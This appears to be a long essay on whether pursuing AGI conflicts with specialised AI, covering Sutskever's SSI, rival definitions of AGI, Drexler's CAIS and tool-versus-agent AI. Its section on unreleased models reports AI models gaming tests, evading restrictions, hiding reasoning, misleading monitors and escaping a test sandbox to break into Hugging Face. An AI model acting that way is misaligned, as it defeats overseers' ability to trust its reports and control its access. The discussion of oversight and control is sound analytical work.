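Sutskever experienced the problem at OpenAI, which turned from a research laboratory into a product company after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. The change reportedly left his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. He fell out with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and left in 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of his new company, SSI, which had about 20 people in Silicon Valley and Tel Aviv and had promised to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one at OpenAI. Investors valued SSI at $30 billion on that basis.

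In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but argued that the gap in research was smaller than it looked. Rivals use much of their computing power to answer customers, need engineers and salespeople, and have many of their researchers working on product features. Patel objected that OpenAI's yearly spending on experiments was still greater than all the money SSI had ever raised. Sutskever answered that the larger companies split their computing power among many more kinds of work. If a large company divides $5.5 billion a year among 50 projects, it can spend $110 million on each, while a smaller one that divides $1 billion among four can spend $250 million on each. But the larger company could easily outspend the smaller one on each project by concentrating on fewer of them, so the argument depends on its being unable or unwilling to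 do so.

Sutskever also thought that testing a new idea takes fairly little computing power, although building the best possible system takes an enormous amount. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current AI boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. None of the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's.

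By then Sutskever was less sure that SSI should sell nothing. When Patel asked whether it still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". He liked that the plan spared the company a commercial "rat race" with difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change his mind because superintelligence might take a long time, and because there was value in letting people see powerful AI at work, which nobody can grasp from an essay. He had also come to think it more important to deploy AI in stages and in advance, and said that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually.

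His idea of what SSI was building had also moved away from AGI. Like Melanie Mitchell, he thought the term had caught on as a reaction to narrow AI. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text, then seemed to produce that general ability, because more of it made models better at almost everything. In his view, the two ideas together set the goal too high. Even a person is not an AGI in this sense, because people know very little at first and learn on the job. He compared a superintelligence to a very bright and eager fifteen-year-old who could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor.

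This idea is close to Goldfeder and colleagues' Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Each copy of the model would become a specialist during its deployment. Patel went further and suggested that the copies could pool what they had learned, which people cannot do, until a single model could do every job. Sun and colleagues did something similar on a tiny scale by distilling five computer-use specialists into one generalist. If pooling worked for whole professions, deploying specialists would be a way to build general AI, and a company that refused to deploy anything would lose its best source of training.

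SSI has since moved towards spending on a larger scale. In July 2026 Nvidia made an investment that SSI said would increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." SSI had no product or revenue yet, and the joint announcement (Nvidia, 2026) still described a safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, had left for Meta in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

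SSI's investors may not be willing to wait as long as its mission statement implies. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that its first language model would appear within days. Globes expected the model to update its own weights as it read, a form of continual learning, which Tworek had wanted to pursue at OpenAI. SSI does not appear to have released the model. If it does, it will have had a little over two years away from the market to develop an idea, but will have entered the market before reaching superintelligence.

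### Whether language models crowded out other research

The AI researcher François Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that its success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and had drawn nearly everyone into work on large language models, leaving other approaches short of people and attention.

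Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to start that rush, largely agreed. He told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everybody began to do the same thing and the world ended up with more companies than ideas. On both men's accounts, a general-purpose model that sold well, not specialised systems, crowded out other research into generality, as Tworek said it did inside OpenAI.

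OpenAI's customers have not covered its costs, and investors have made up the difference because they expect customers to cover them later. This complicates the usual reply that products pay for research, and that without ChatGPT there would be much less money for anybody's ideas. SSI raised money without customers. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts its total at $8 billion, $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Singh also cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that had raised $23 billion in two years, although fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product.

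Still, much of this money comes indirectly from products. Nvidia can afford to back SSI because it sells processors to the companies that run chatbots and agents, and according to Globes, SSI will probably repay the investment by buying processors too. Founders who have helped to build a successful product also find it easier to raise billions. The boom that Chollet blames for depriving other approaches of resources has therefore started, after a delay, to fund some of them.

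Nobody can check his estimate of five to ten years, because nobody knows how the decade would have gone without ChatGPT. Language models have turned out to be a better route than he suggested. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude has since helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The complaint about publishing is easier to support. Sutskever declined to tell Patel his ideas about how machines could learn as people do, saying that companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. SSI is among the most secretive of those companies.

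If Sutskever is right that new ideas are cheap to test, the reply that products bring in money for research applies better to the later stages of research than to the earlier ones. A small team can try an idea with modest funds, so the main shortage is of people willing to try something unfashionable. Scaling up a promising idea takes billions, and SSI itself needed Nvidia once it had something worth scaling, so the money that products attract matters much more at that stage.

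### Models that may be too dangerous to sell

OpenAI's products and its general research have supported each other partly because its best models could go on sale. On 24 November 2026 Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be sold. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. During reinforcement learning, a capable model can learn to cheat on its tests or get round its restrictions instead of doing the work. The models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly give misleading explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them.

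One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI had already admitted that two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

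OpenAI had also begun to hold back some of its general capability before the report appeared. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that it withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. It released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI did sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but trained it to refuse advanced hacking tasks and gave less restricted access only to selected security experts. Most customers who buy an agent built on Astra therefore cannot use all of the model's capabilities.

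Some of Axios' sources thought that the problems could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to keep the strongest models from the public but offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. In mathematics, for example, a company could run a powerful model on its own computers and sell only the proofs, after Lean had checked them. The customer would not need to trust the model's explanations or let it use a computer. Like Numina-Lean-Agent, such a service would be a specialised system built around a general model, but its builders would narrow it for safety rather than performance.

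This would protect customers better than it protected the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still under test, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Many useful jobs also lack a checker like Lean. An agent that negotiates contracts or manages a hospital's supplies has to act in the world, where a hidden mistake could do far more harm than a failed proof.

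Withholding models would also reduce the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on. A company that trains a leading model but cannot sell it is in SSI's position, with far higher costs. It could sell smaller or more restricted models and use the strongest one to help train them. But it would be under constant pressure to release the strongest one, and some of Axios' sources fear executives will put profit before safety. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even when this cost it money, and it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

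Withholding models can also harm safety. Patel argued in his conversation with Sutskever that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, found faults and corrected them. Sutskever had come to favour gradual deployment because he thought people need to see powerful AI before they can prepare for it. If companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders learn about the dangers only from weaker models. OpenAI had long said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, which is a reason to keep building them but not necessarily to sell them.

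At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far beyond human intelligence their systems may go, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had said in September that OpenAI must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it lacks confidence in a model's safety. Under such limits, companies could keep turning their existing general models into better specialised agents while they waited for permission to build stronger ones.

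## What unclear goals would imply

After several attempts to define AGI in a contract, OpenAI and Microsoft removed it from their payment terms. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) had already argued that AGI makes a poor goal for the whole field because people disagree so much about what it is. They presented their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. If they are right, the claim that AGI conflicts with specialised AI, or has merged with it, may be true under one meaning of the term and false under another.

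### How a vague goal can mislead a field

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not define AGI themselves. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing goals well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Three of the traps matter most for specialised AI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and assume that they share a goal. A laboratory director, an investor and a government minister may all support AGI, although the director means a machine that learns as a child does, the investor means software that replaces office staff, and the minister means an advantage over China. All three would approve the same budget but hope for different results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested ideas as such. Researchers who study privacy and fairness openly debate the competing meanings of both terms.

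In a goal lottery, incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that isn't justified on its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this happened with definitions of AGI based on economic value, and with the race for top scores on popular tests. They also cite the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while companies invested heavily in expert systems. This example complicates their case, because expert systems were specialised and neural networks turned out to be the more general method. Money and fashion can evidently distort research in favour of either general or specialised systems, whether or not anyone uses the term AGI.

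Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, the work that programmers leave for later when they take a shortcut. A hospital that buys a general model "for everything" can put off deciding which tasks it is for, how many errors are tolerable and who will check the results. The staff will still have to decide these things, perhaps after a mistake. Researchers can put off similar decisions because "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' count. It can mean the number of tasks a system performs, the number it could learn, the variety of data it accepts, or how well it performs on data unlike its training data. One of the eight comes from Newell and Ernst's 1965 work, which called a program general if it accepted problems in a general language.

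They recommend that researchers state their goals specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more people in choosing them, including users, data labellers and experts from other fields. Only the advice to pursue many goals would directly take resources from work on AGI, because it includes sharing computing power more evenly. It would not necessarily favour specialised systems, since a general learner could be one of the goals.

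Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. Their example is Morris and colleagues, who graded AI systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, and tied the levels to particular measures and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work helps and that they cannot rule out its success. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it offers one grand vision for the field, which is at odds with pursuing many goals. They also argue that no definition can remove the hopes and fears that people now attach to the word.

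Their worry about the word applies more to public debate than to research. Physicists, for example, use "energy" precisely, whatever other people mean by it. Their worry about a single vision applies more widely, to any one goal for the whole field. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is another attempt at a better definition under a new name. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as a unifying goal, in case the field needs one. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, since a company that sells video filters and a laboratory that studies malaria could both claim to be pursuing it.

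### A map of the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Those tasks could be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. The table applies both criteria to the wording of six goals.

| Goal | Do or learn | Which tasks |
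|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Do | Anything a computer could simulate |
| Chollet (2019) | Learn | New problems of many kinds, with people as the reference point |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Do | Mental tasks that a well-educated adult can do |
| Nilsson (2005) | Learn | Paid human jobs |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Do | Most economically valuable work |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (2026) | Learn | Anything people can do, and other useful tasks |

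Goldfeder and colleagues group the definitions into "adaptive generalists", which emphasise efficient learning, "cognitive mirrors", which aim to reproduce the range of human abilities, and "economic engines", which emphasise useful work. They leave out whether a machine really understands anything or has experiences, because no test could settle it. They then reject most existing definitions for failing one of three requirements: that the goal be achievable, that it be consistent with the word "general", and that researchers be able to measure progress towards it. They reject the Charter's sentence twice, once under OpenAI's name and once under that of Morris and colleagues, for a different fault each time.

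### Three executives and three tests

The heads of AI companies disagree as much as the researchers do. In January 2026 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told CNBC that by some definitions AI had already passed human ability. Her main example was programming, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). She added that Anthropic's model Claude still could not do many things that people can. Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated* quotes her as saying that the idea was perhaps "just outdated".

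Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further in March and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The test they were discussing was whether an AI could run a company worth a billion dollars. Huang imagined an agent creating an app that was briefly popular and then died away. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he said, according to the interview notes *From Jensen Huang*. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

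Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the Big Technology podcast that he was "70 to 80% there" (cited by R&D World). By AGI he meant a system with a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A few days earlier, his colleague Sam Altman had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

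Amodei was talking about one occupation, Huang about one lucrative success, and Brockman about a minimum standard across many tasks. All three could be right about the same model. Between the spring and September, OpenAI built a much stronger model and Brockman changed his mind. He gave no scale for his percentages, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from better technology and how much from a different threshold.

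### One contract-review agent, four definitions

An invented example shows what these differences mean for specialised AI. A company's purchasing department uses an agent that runs on a licensed general model. It checks each supplier's draft contract against a list of 40 terms the company will or won't accept, flags problems such as a missing limit on liability, and proposes new wording. In a test, the agent finds 95% of the problems and the company's lawyers find 90%.

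The example is close to what companies already sell. Fried reports that OpenAI's launch video for Astra showed the model formatting a legal contract. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, as saying that Astra approached legal work the way a discerning lawyer does. OpenAI published his remark in its own announcement, so it is closer to an endorsement than a test result.

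Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reads the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter as two requirements, breadth and autonomy. If a lawyer has to approve every change, the contract-review agent fails on autonomy. If it can send the contract back by itself, whether it counts as progress towards AGI depends on whether the Charter's plural "systems" means that many systems can meet the definition together. Suppose contract review accounts for 0.2% of the value of all work. If systems can qualify together, the agent is a small step towards AGI, and just over 250 equally valuable specialists would cover most of the economy. If each system has to be that broad by itself, none of these specialists would be progress towards AGI.

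*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws on a leading theory of human intelligence to divide the mind into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. In their own tests, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The tests cover abilities that well-educated people commonly have and deliberately leave out specialised professional knowledge, so the agent's skill with liability clauses adds nothing to the score. Better reading of contracts would add nothing either, because GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing.

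The agent could even give a misleading impression of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers often compensate by giving a model a search tool, or by putting a whole archive into the text it is working from. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. An agent that searches the company's old contracts before each review relies on such a workaround. But if the agent could learn from a single correction that the company never accepts Swiss courts, and apply the rule unprompted months later, it would gain part of an ability that those models lacked. On this definition, that memory would be progress towards AGI, unlike the agent's legal skill.

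Chollet's measure of learning efficiency adjusts for prior knowledge and practice, so the agent's 95% means little unless we know how the agent reached it. One developer might fine-tune a model on 100,000 reviewed contracts, while another gives an agent 50 contracts and a written guide. If both reach the same accuracy, the agent's result is much better evidence of general intelligence. But the agent's underlying model was probably trained on thousands of contracts and legal textbooks, which also counts as practice. A fairer test would use the contract law of an invented country.

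ARC-AGI-3, a test in the spirit of Chollet's definition, also avoids relying on prior knowledge, by putting an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which erase that reasoning between moves. The model was the same both times, so even a measure of learning depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that Astra's result does not prove AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules.

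**Legg and Hutter.** Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward that the agent π can expect there, between 0 and 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. One with a thousand-bit program has a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and simulating contract review, with its language, laws and suppliers, would surely take far more than a thousand bits. Doing it perfectly would therefore raise the score by practically nothing. The agent might also score lower than the model it runs on. If its scaffold refuses everything except contracts, it gives up rewards in many simpler environments.

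| Definition | Is the agent progress towards AGI? | Would enough specialists amount to AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, systems counted together | Yes, a little | Yes, once they cover most valuable work |
| Charter, each system by itself | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only if it gains a lasting memory or another missing ability | Not through professional skills |
| Chollet | Only if it learned the work from little practice | No, but a system that quickly learned each specialty might |
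| Legg and Hutter | By a negligible amount, and possibly the reverse | Not in practice |

The definitions therefore lead to different conclusions about one half of the convergence claim, that specialists add up to generality. On one reading of the Charter they do, almost by definition, while Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't count the skills that make specialists useful. Researchers can test the other half, that general models are the best base for specialised agents, without deciding what AGI is. They can compare existing general models with existing specialists, as the experiments with Lean provers and computer-use agents did.

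### Four inferences from a vague goal

If AGI has no agreed meaning, several conclusions might seem to follow about its relation to specialised AI.

The most practical implication is that laboratories without a definite goal drift towards what they can measure and sell, so the two pursuits converge by default. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues provide some of the premises, saying that developers prefer definitions of intelligence that are convenient for benchmarks or for selling products. Brockman's account of OpenAI's strategy also fits. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes him as saying that text models are "going to go to AGI". In the same interview he explained that OpenAI had to choose among applications because it lacked the computing power even for its top two, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He wanted one general layer that OpenAI could point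 at each application "in a very thin way", according to R&D World, and gave up the video generator Sora partly because it needed a separate line of models. Under this plan, the product and the route to AGI are largely the same model.

But vagueness probably isn't the main cause of the drift. Safe Superintelligence had one stated goal and no products, and its investors still began to press for a product. Even a laboratory with a clear definition of AGI would need money for chips. The convergence is also partial, because it covers only work that has a score or a customer, and the drift can leave the rest of both pursuits short of resources. Continual learning is one of the largest gaps on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, yet Jerry Tworek reportedly could not get enough resources for it at OpenAI. A specialised system for diagnosing a disease that affects two hundred people would be left out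 too.

If every agent counts as a step towards AGI, the convergence claim also seems impossible to refute. A company could call a video app a step towards AGI because it teaches a model about the physical world, then say the same about closing the app because that frees chips for coding agents. An observation supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. If the company would have called either decision progress, neither supports the convergence claim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list irrefutability among the problems that vague goals cause in AI research.

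The remedy is to say beforehand what would count against the claim. The developer of the contract-review agent could predict that training a model on contract review will also improve its scores on unrelated reasoning tests by a stated amount, compared with a copy trained on general text with the same amount of computation. If the improvement does not appear, the claim has failed for contract review. Hassabis made a similar claim about programming and admitted that he wanted much more evidence. Those who see a conflict also need to say what would count against their claim, including Goldfeder and colleagues when they appeal to hidden specialisation.

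Even if AGI is not a definite aim, pursuing it could still conflict with building specialised agents. Two teams that want the same chips are in conflict over resources, whether or not either can say exactly what it wants them for. Methods can also conflict, whatever their users hope to achieve. Aims themselves can conflict when one is somewhat vague. A family that wants "a better life" abroad may not have chosen a country, but its plans already conflict with a grandmother's wish that everyone stay in the village.

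One can check for such a conflict by asking whether it exists under every serious definition of AGI. For example, people who want AI to stay narrow because they think broad systems are dangerous oppose AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues, Chollet, and Legg and Hutter define it, because all these definitions require one system with broad abilities. Their aim does not conflict with the Charter's definition if 251 narrow systems may pass the test together. They therefore disagree with most people who pursue AGI, but not necessarily with a company that would be satisfied with automating most work one job at a time. Vague goals make it hard to tell which companies they disagree with.

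A vague aim may instead make a conflict worse by directing money while hiding what the money displaces. There is good evidence that talk of AGI attracts money. Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and R&D World quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, calling the premise that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that interested parties can project whatever they like onto AGI to support their calls for power and resources. Fortune (2026) reports that when Huang again declared that AGI had been achieved in September, this time because of Astra, Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

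Fortune reports, however, that Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the first trading day after Huang's September declaration, and by 0.3% after the one in March. This is little evidence that the declarations themselves attracted investment, although investors may have bought shares long before because they expected AGI. A company also doesn't seem to need the term to raise money. Daniela Amodei thinks it may be outdated, and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids it and writes of "powerful AI" instead, yet Anthropic has not found it hard to attract investors.

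Evidence that the vagueness hides a conflict is harder to find, because people rarely record disagreements they never had. Suppose a company has $100 million for "AGI" and gives $70 million to its chatbot, $20 million to agents for lawyers and accountants, and $10 million to new ways of learning. Each team can say that it is working towards AGI, so nobody has to defend the split. They would have to if the company defined AGI. Under the Charter's definition, the $20 million looks well spent and perhaps too little. Under Chollet's, the $10 million should probably be much larger. Tworek's dispute with OpenAI's chief scientist looks like an argument of this sort, and outsiders learned of it only when Tworek left. But he knew that he was not getting what he wanted, so the vague goal did not hide the conflict from those involved. It is more likely to hide such conflicts from investors and the public.

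### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the more radical view that agreeing on a definition would not matter much. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

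They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. A definition can concern a system's effects on the world, as the Charter's does, but those effects depend on what people allow the system to do. However able an AI is, it cannot outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run experiments on patients. A definition can concern what goes on inside a system, such as whether it understands causes, but this is very hard to observe. Or it can concern behaviour on tests, but then developers build systems that pass the tests and may not be useful. They argue that people could therefore recognise AGI only after its effects had appeared.

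Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI capabilities can be general, but usefulness mostly has to come one field at a time. The contract-review agent may read contracts better than a lawyer on the day the company buys the model, but the company still has to connect it to its archive, decide who is liable when it misses a clause, persuade its insurer and retrain its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan note that electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy for such reasons. Daniela Amodei has made a similar point, though her company, Anthropic, would like adoption to go faster. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, she said that adoption can stall for "human reasons", such as slow purchasing and unclear uses. If this is right, the general model and the specialised work are two stages of one process, and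 a country or company that spends everything on the model will have neglected the stage that makes it useful.

Kapoor and Narayanan also show how easily a general system can borrow a specialist's ability. Language models play chess poorly, they write, but a future agent could play at a superhuman level by downloading a chess engine. In 2025 they thought OpenAI's o3 might well meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many ordinary tasks. They gave the example of booking travel, for which nobody had yet released a useful agent. By September 2026 OpenAI was showing Astra booking a tennis court, so that gap has narrowed, though a demonstration doesn't establish that a product is reliable.

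*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to a longer work by Kapoor and Narayanan on which their argument about milestones rests. Its main objection is that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology. Electricity gave people better tools, whereas AI may do the thinking itself, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide. The reply also disputes their view that useful products will always need a great deal of hand-built, field-specific software, pointing out that by 2026 Claude had written about 90% of the code of Claude Code. This is its strongest point about specialisation. If a general model can write the connections, checks and instructions that a contract-review agent needs, it can do much of the specialised stage itself, which could then take weeks instead of years, although the insurer and the purchasing department may be no quicker.

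The other main objection concerns control. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings allow it to change, and argue that people can withhold power however capable the system becomes. The reply argues that intelligence has always helped people to gain power. A more direct reason to doubt that people can withhold power is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them, and gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from a model that acts while its developer is still evaluating it.

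Some thresholds do lead people to act at once. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for more safety testing after concluding that its hacking abilities might reach the level the company calls "critical", meaning that a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. When Astra did reach that level, OpenAI restricted access to these abilities. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era after these events, and his remark prompted no comparable action. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could matter a great deal and might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can attack power grids, AI that can do all of AI research by itself, and AI that does almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI that improves itself might bring sudden changes and call for early warning of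 it, but they note that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability. OpenAI's threshold for hacking is specific enough to test, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would want, and it would apply even to an agent that could only hack.

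## Proposals to build specialised AI instead of AGI

Some researchers and politicians want to limit how general AI becomes, whereas OpenAI's threshold for hacking limits one dangerous ability. They treat specialised AI as an alternative to AGI and prefer it because it is not general. Their aim conflicts with the pursuit of AGI, but specialised AI is an alternative only if it can do most of what people want from AGI without becoming AGI.

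### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task, could provide the abilities of very advanced AI without a single agent that has goals of its own. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). As companies added services, the collection would cover more of what people want done. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

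He gives translation as one example of how a service can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow task. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. Extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would help it translate better, but if its developers trained it for both quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only to translate.

The most important services would build other services. If a hospital wanted a program to read handwritten prescriptions, some services would interpret the request and ask what to do with illegible ones, others would design and test the program, and others would monitor it in use. The finished program would not be able to improve itself. Drexler saw practical advantages in keeping development separate from the product. Developers can test a product thoroughly before release if it stays the same afterwards, and they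 can use the experience of many copies to improve the next version, as with a fleet of self-driving cars that covers millions of miles a day.

Drexler also thought this was the most direct route to superintelligence. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the work of AI researchers, and each improvement speeds up the next. The acceleration would come from research tools that people direct, without any agent needing to rewrite itself. Companies would therefore gain little by building an AGI agent, though they would still sell agents that do particular jobs. Drexler still saw risks, including services that help people build dangerous agents, and he called for more study of how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

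### Ngo's case for unified agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), published on Thinking Complete. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding the law as a lawyer does. But he expected the first strongly superhuman system to be a unified agent with open-ended goals.

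Ngo began by noting that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, are agents who learned by interacting with the world fairly freely. He also doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He added that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities into one system, especially if that system could learn new tasks without retraining.

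Ngo argues that CAIS therefore faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Whatever combines them needs a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator may itself become the dangerous general system. Companies would also have reason to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company may hand the whole business over to AI with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

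Events have since supported both men in part. Developers found it efficient to put shared abilities into one system. Claude Code runs on a general model, and o3 made a specialised contest programmer unnecessary. But companies also train these models centrally and sell agents for particular jobs, much as Drexler described. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applies his framework to large language models and describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

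This makes CAIS more plausible but less of an alternative to AGI. A contract-review agent provides a bounded service, but the owner of the model inside it can use that model for almost anything. Ngo had warned that "service" might prove as fuzzy a concept as AGI. In a later comment, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, he said that Drexler's main concern was modularity, meaning a system made of separate parts, whereas Ngo expected unified AGIs. Today's agents have modular scaffolds around largely unified models, so neither prediction fits them completely.

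### Tools that advise and agents that act

Another proposal is to build "tool AI", which gives people information but does not act on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea, used the example of Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives two reasons to expect that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. The economic reason is based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else makes the process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose an agent reviews a contract in two minutes and a lawyer takes 18 minutes to approve the result. Here h is 0.9, so even an instant agent would make the process only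 1.11 times as fast. Removing the lawyer would make it ten times as fast.

People working with an AI may also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", players choose moves with the help of chess engines. Gwern says that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

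Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. Similarly, clinical trials that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often need only a fraction of the patients that fixed-size trials need. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

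The experiments with Lean support the claim about intelligence, since Claude Opus 4.5 proved far more theorems when it could submit a proof, read the errors and try again. However, the model needed to act only on a proof checker, while the economic argument depends on AI acting in the world, such as by sending the contract to the supplier. A regulator could therefore let AI systems act freely in closed environments and require a person's approval for anything outside them. This would be slower but keep much of the gain in ability, provided the environments were actually closed, unlike the one that OpenAI models escaped from before breaking into Hugging Face.

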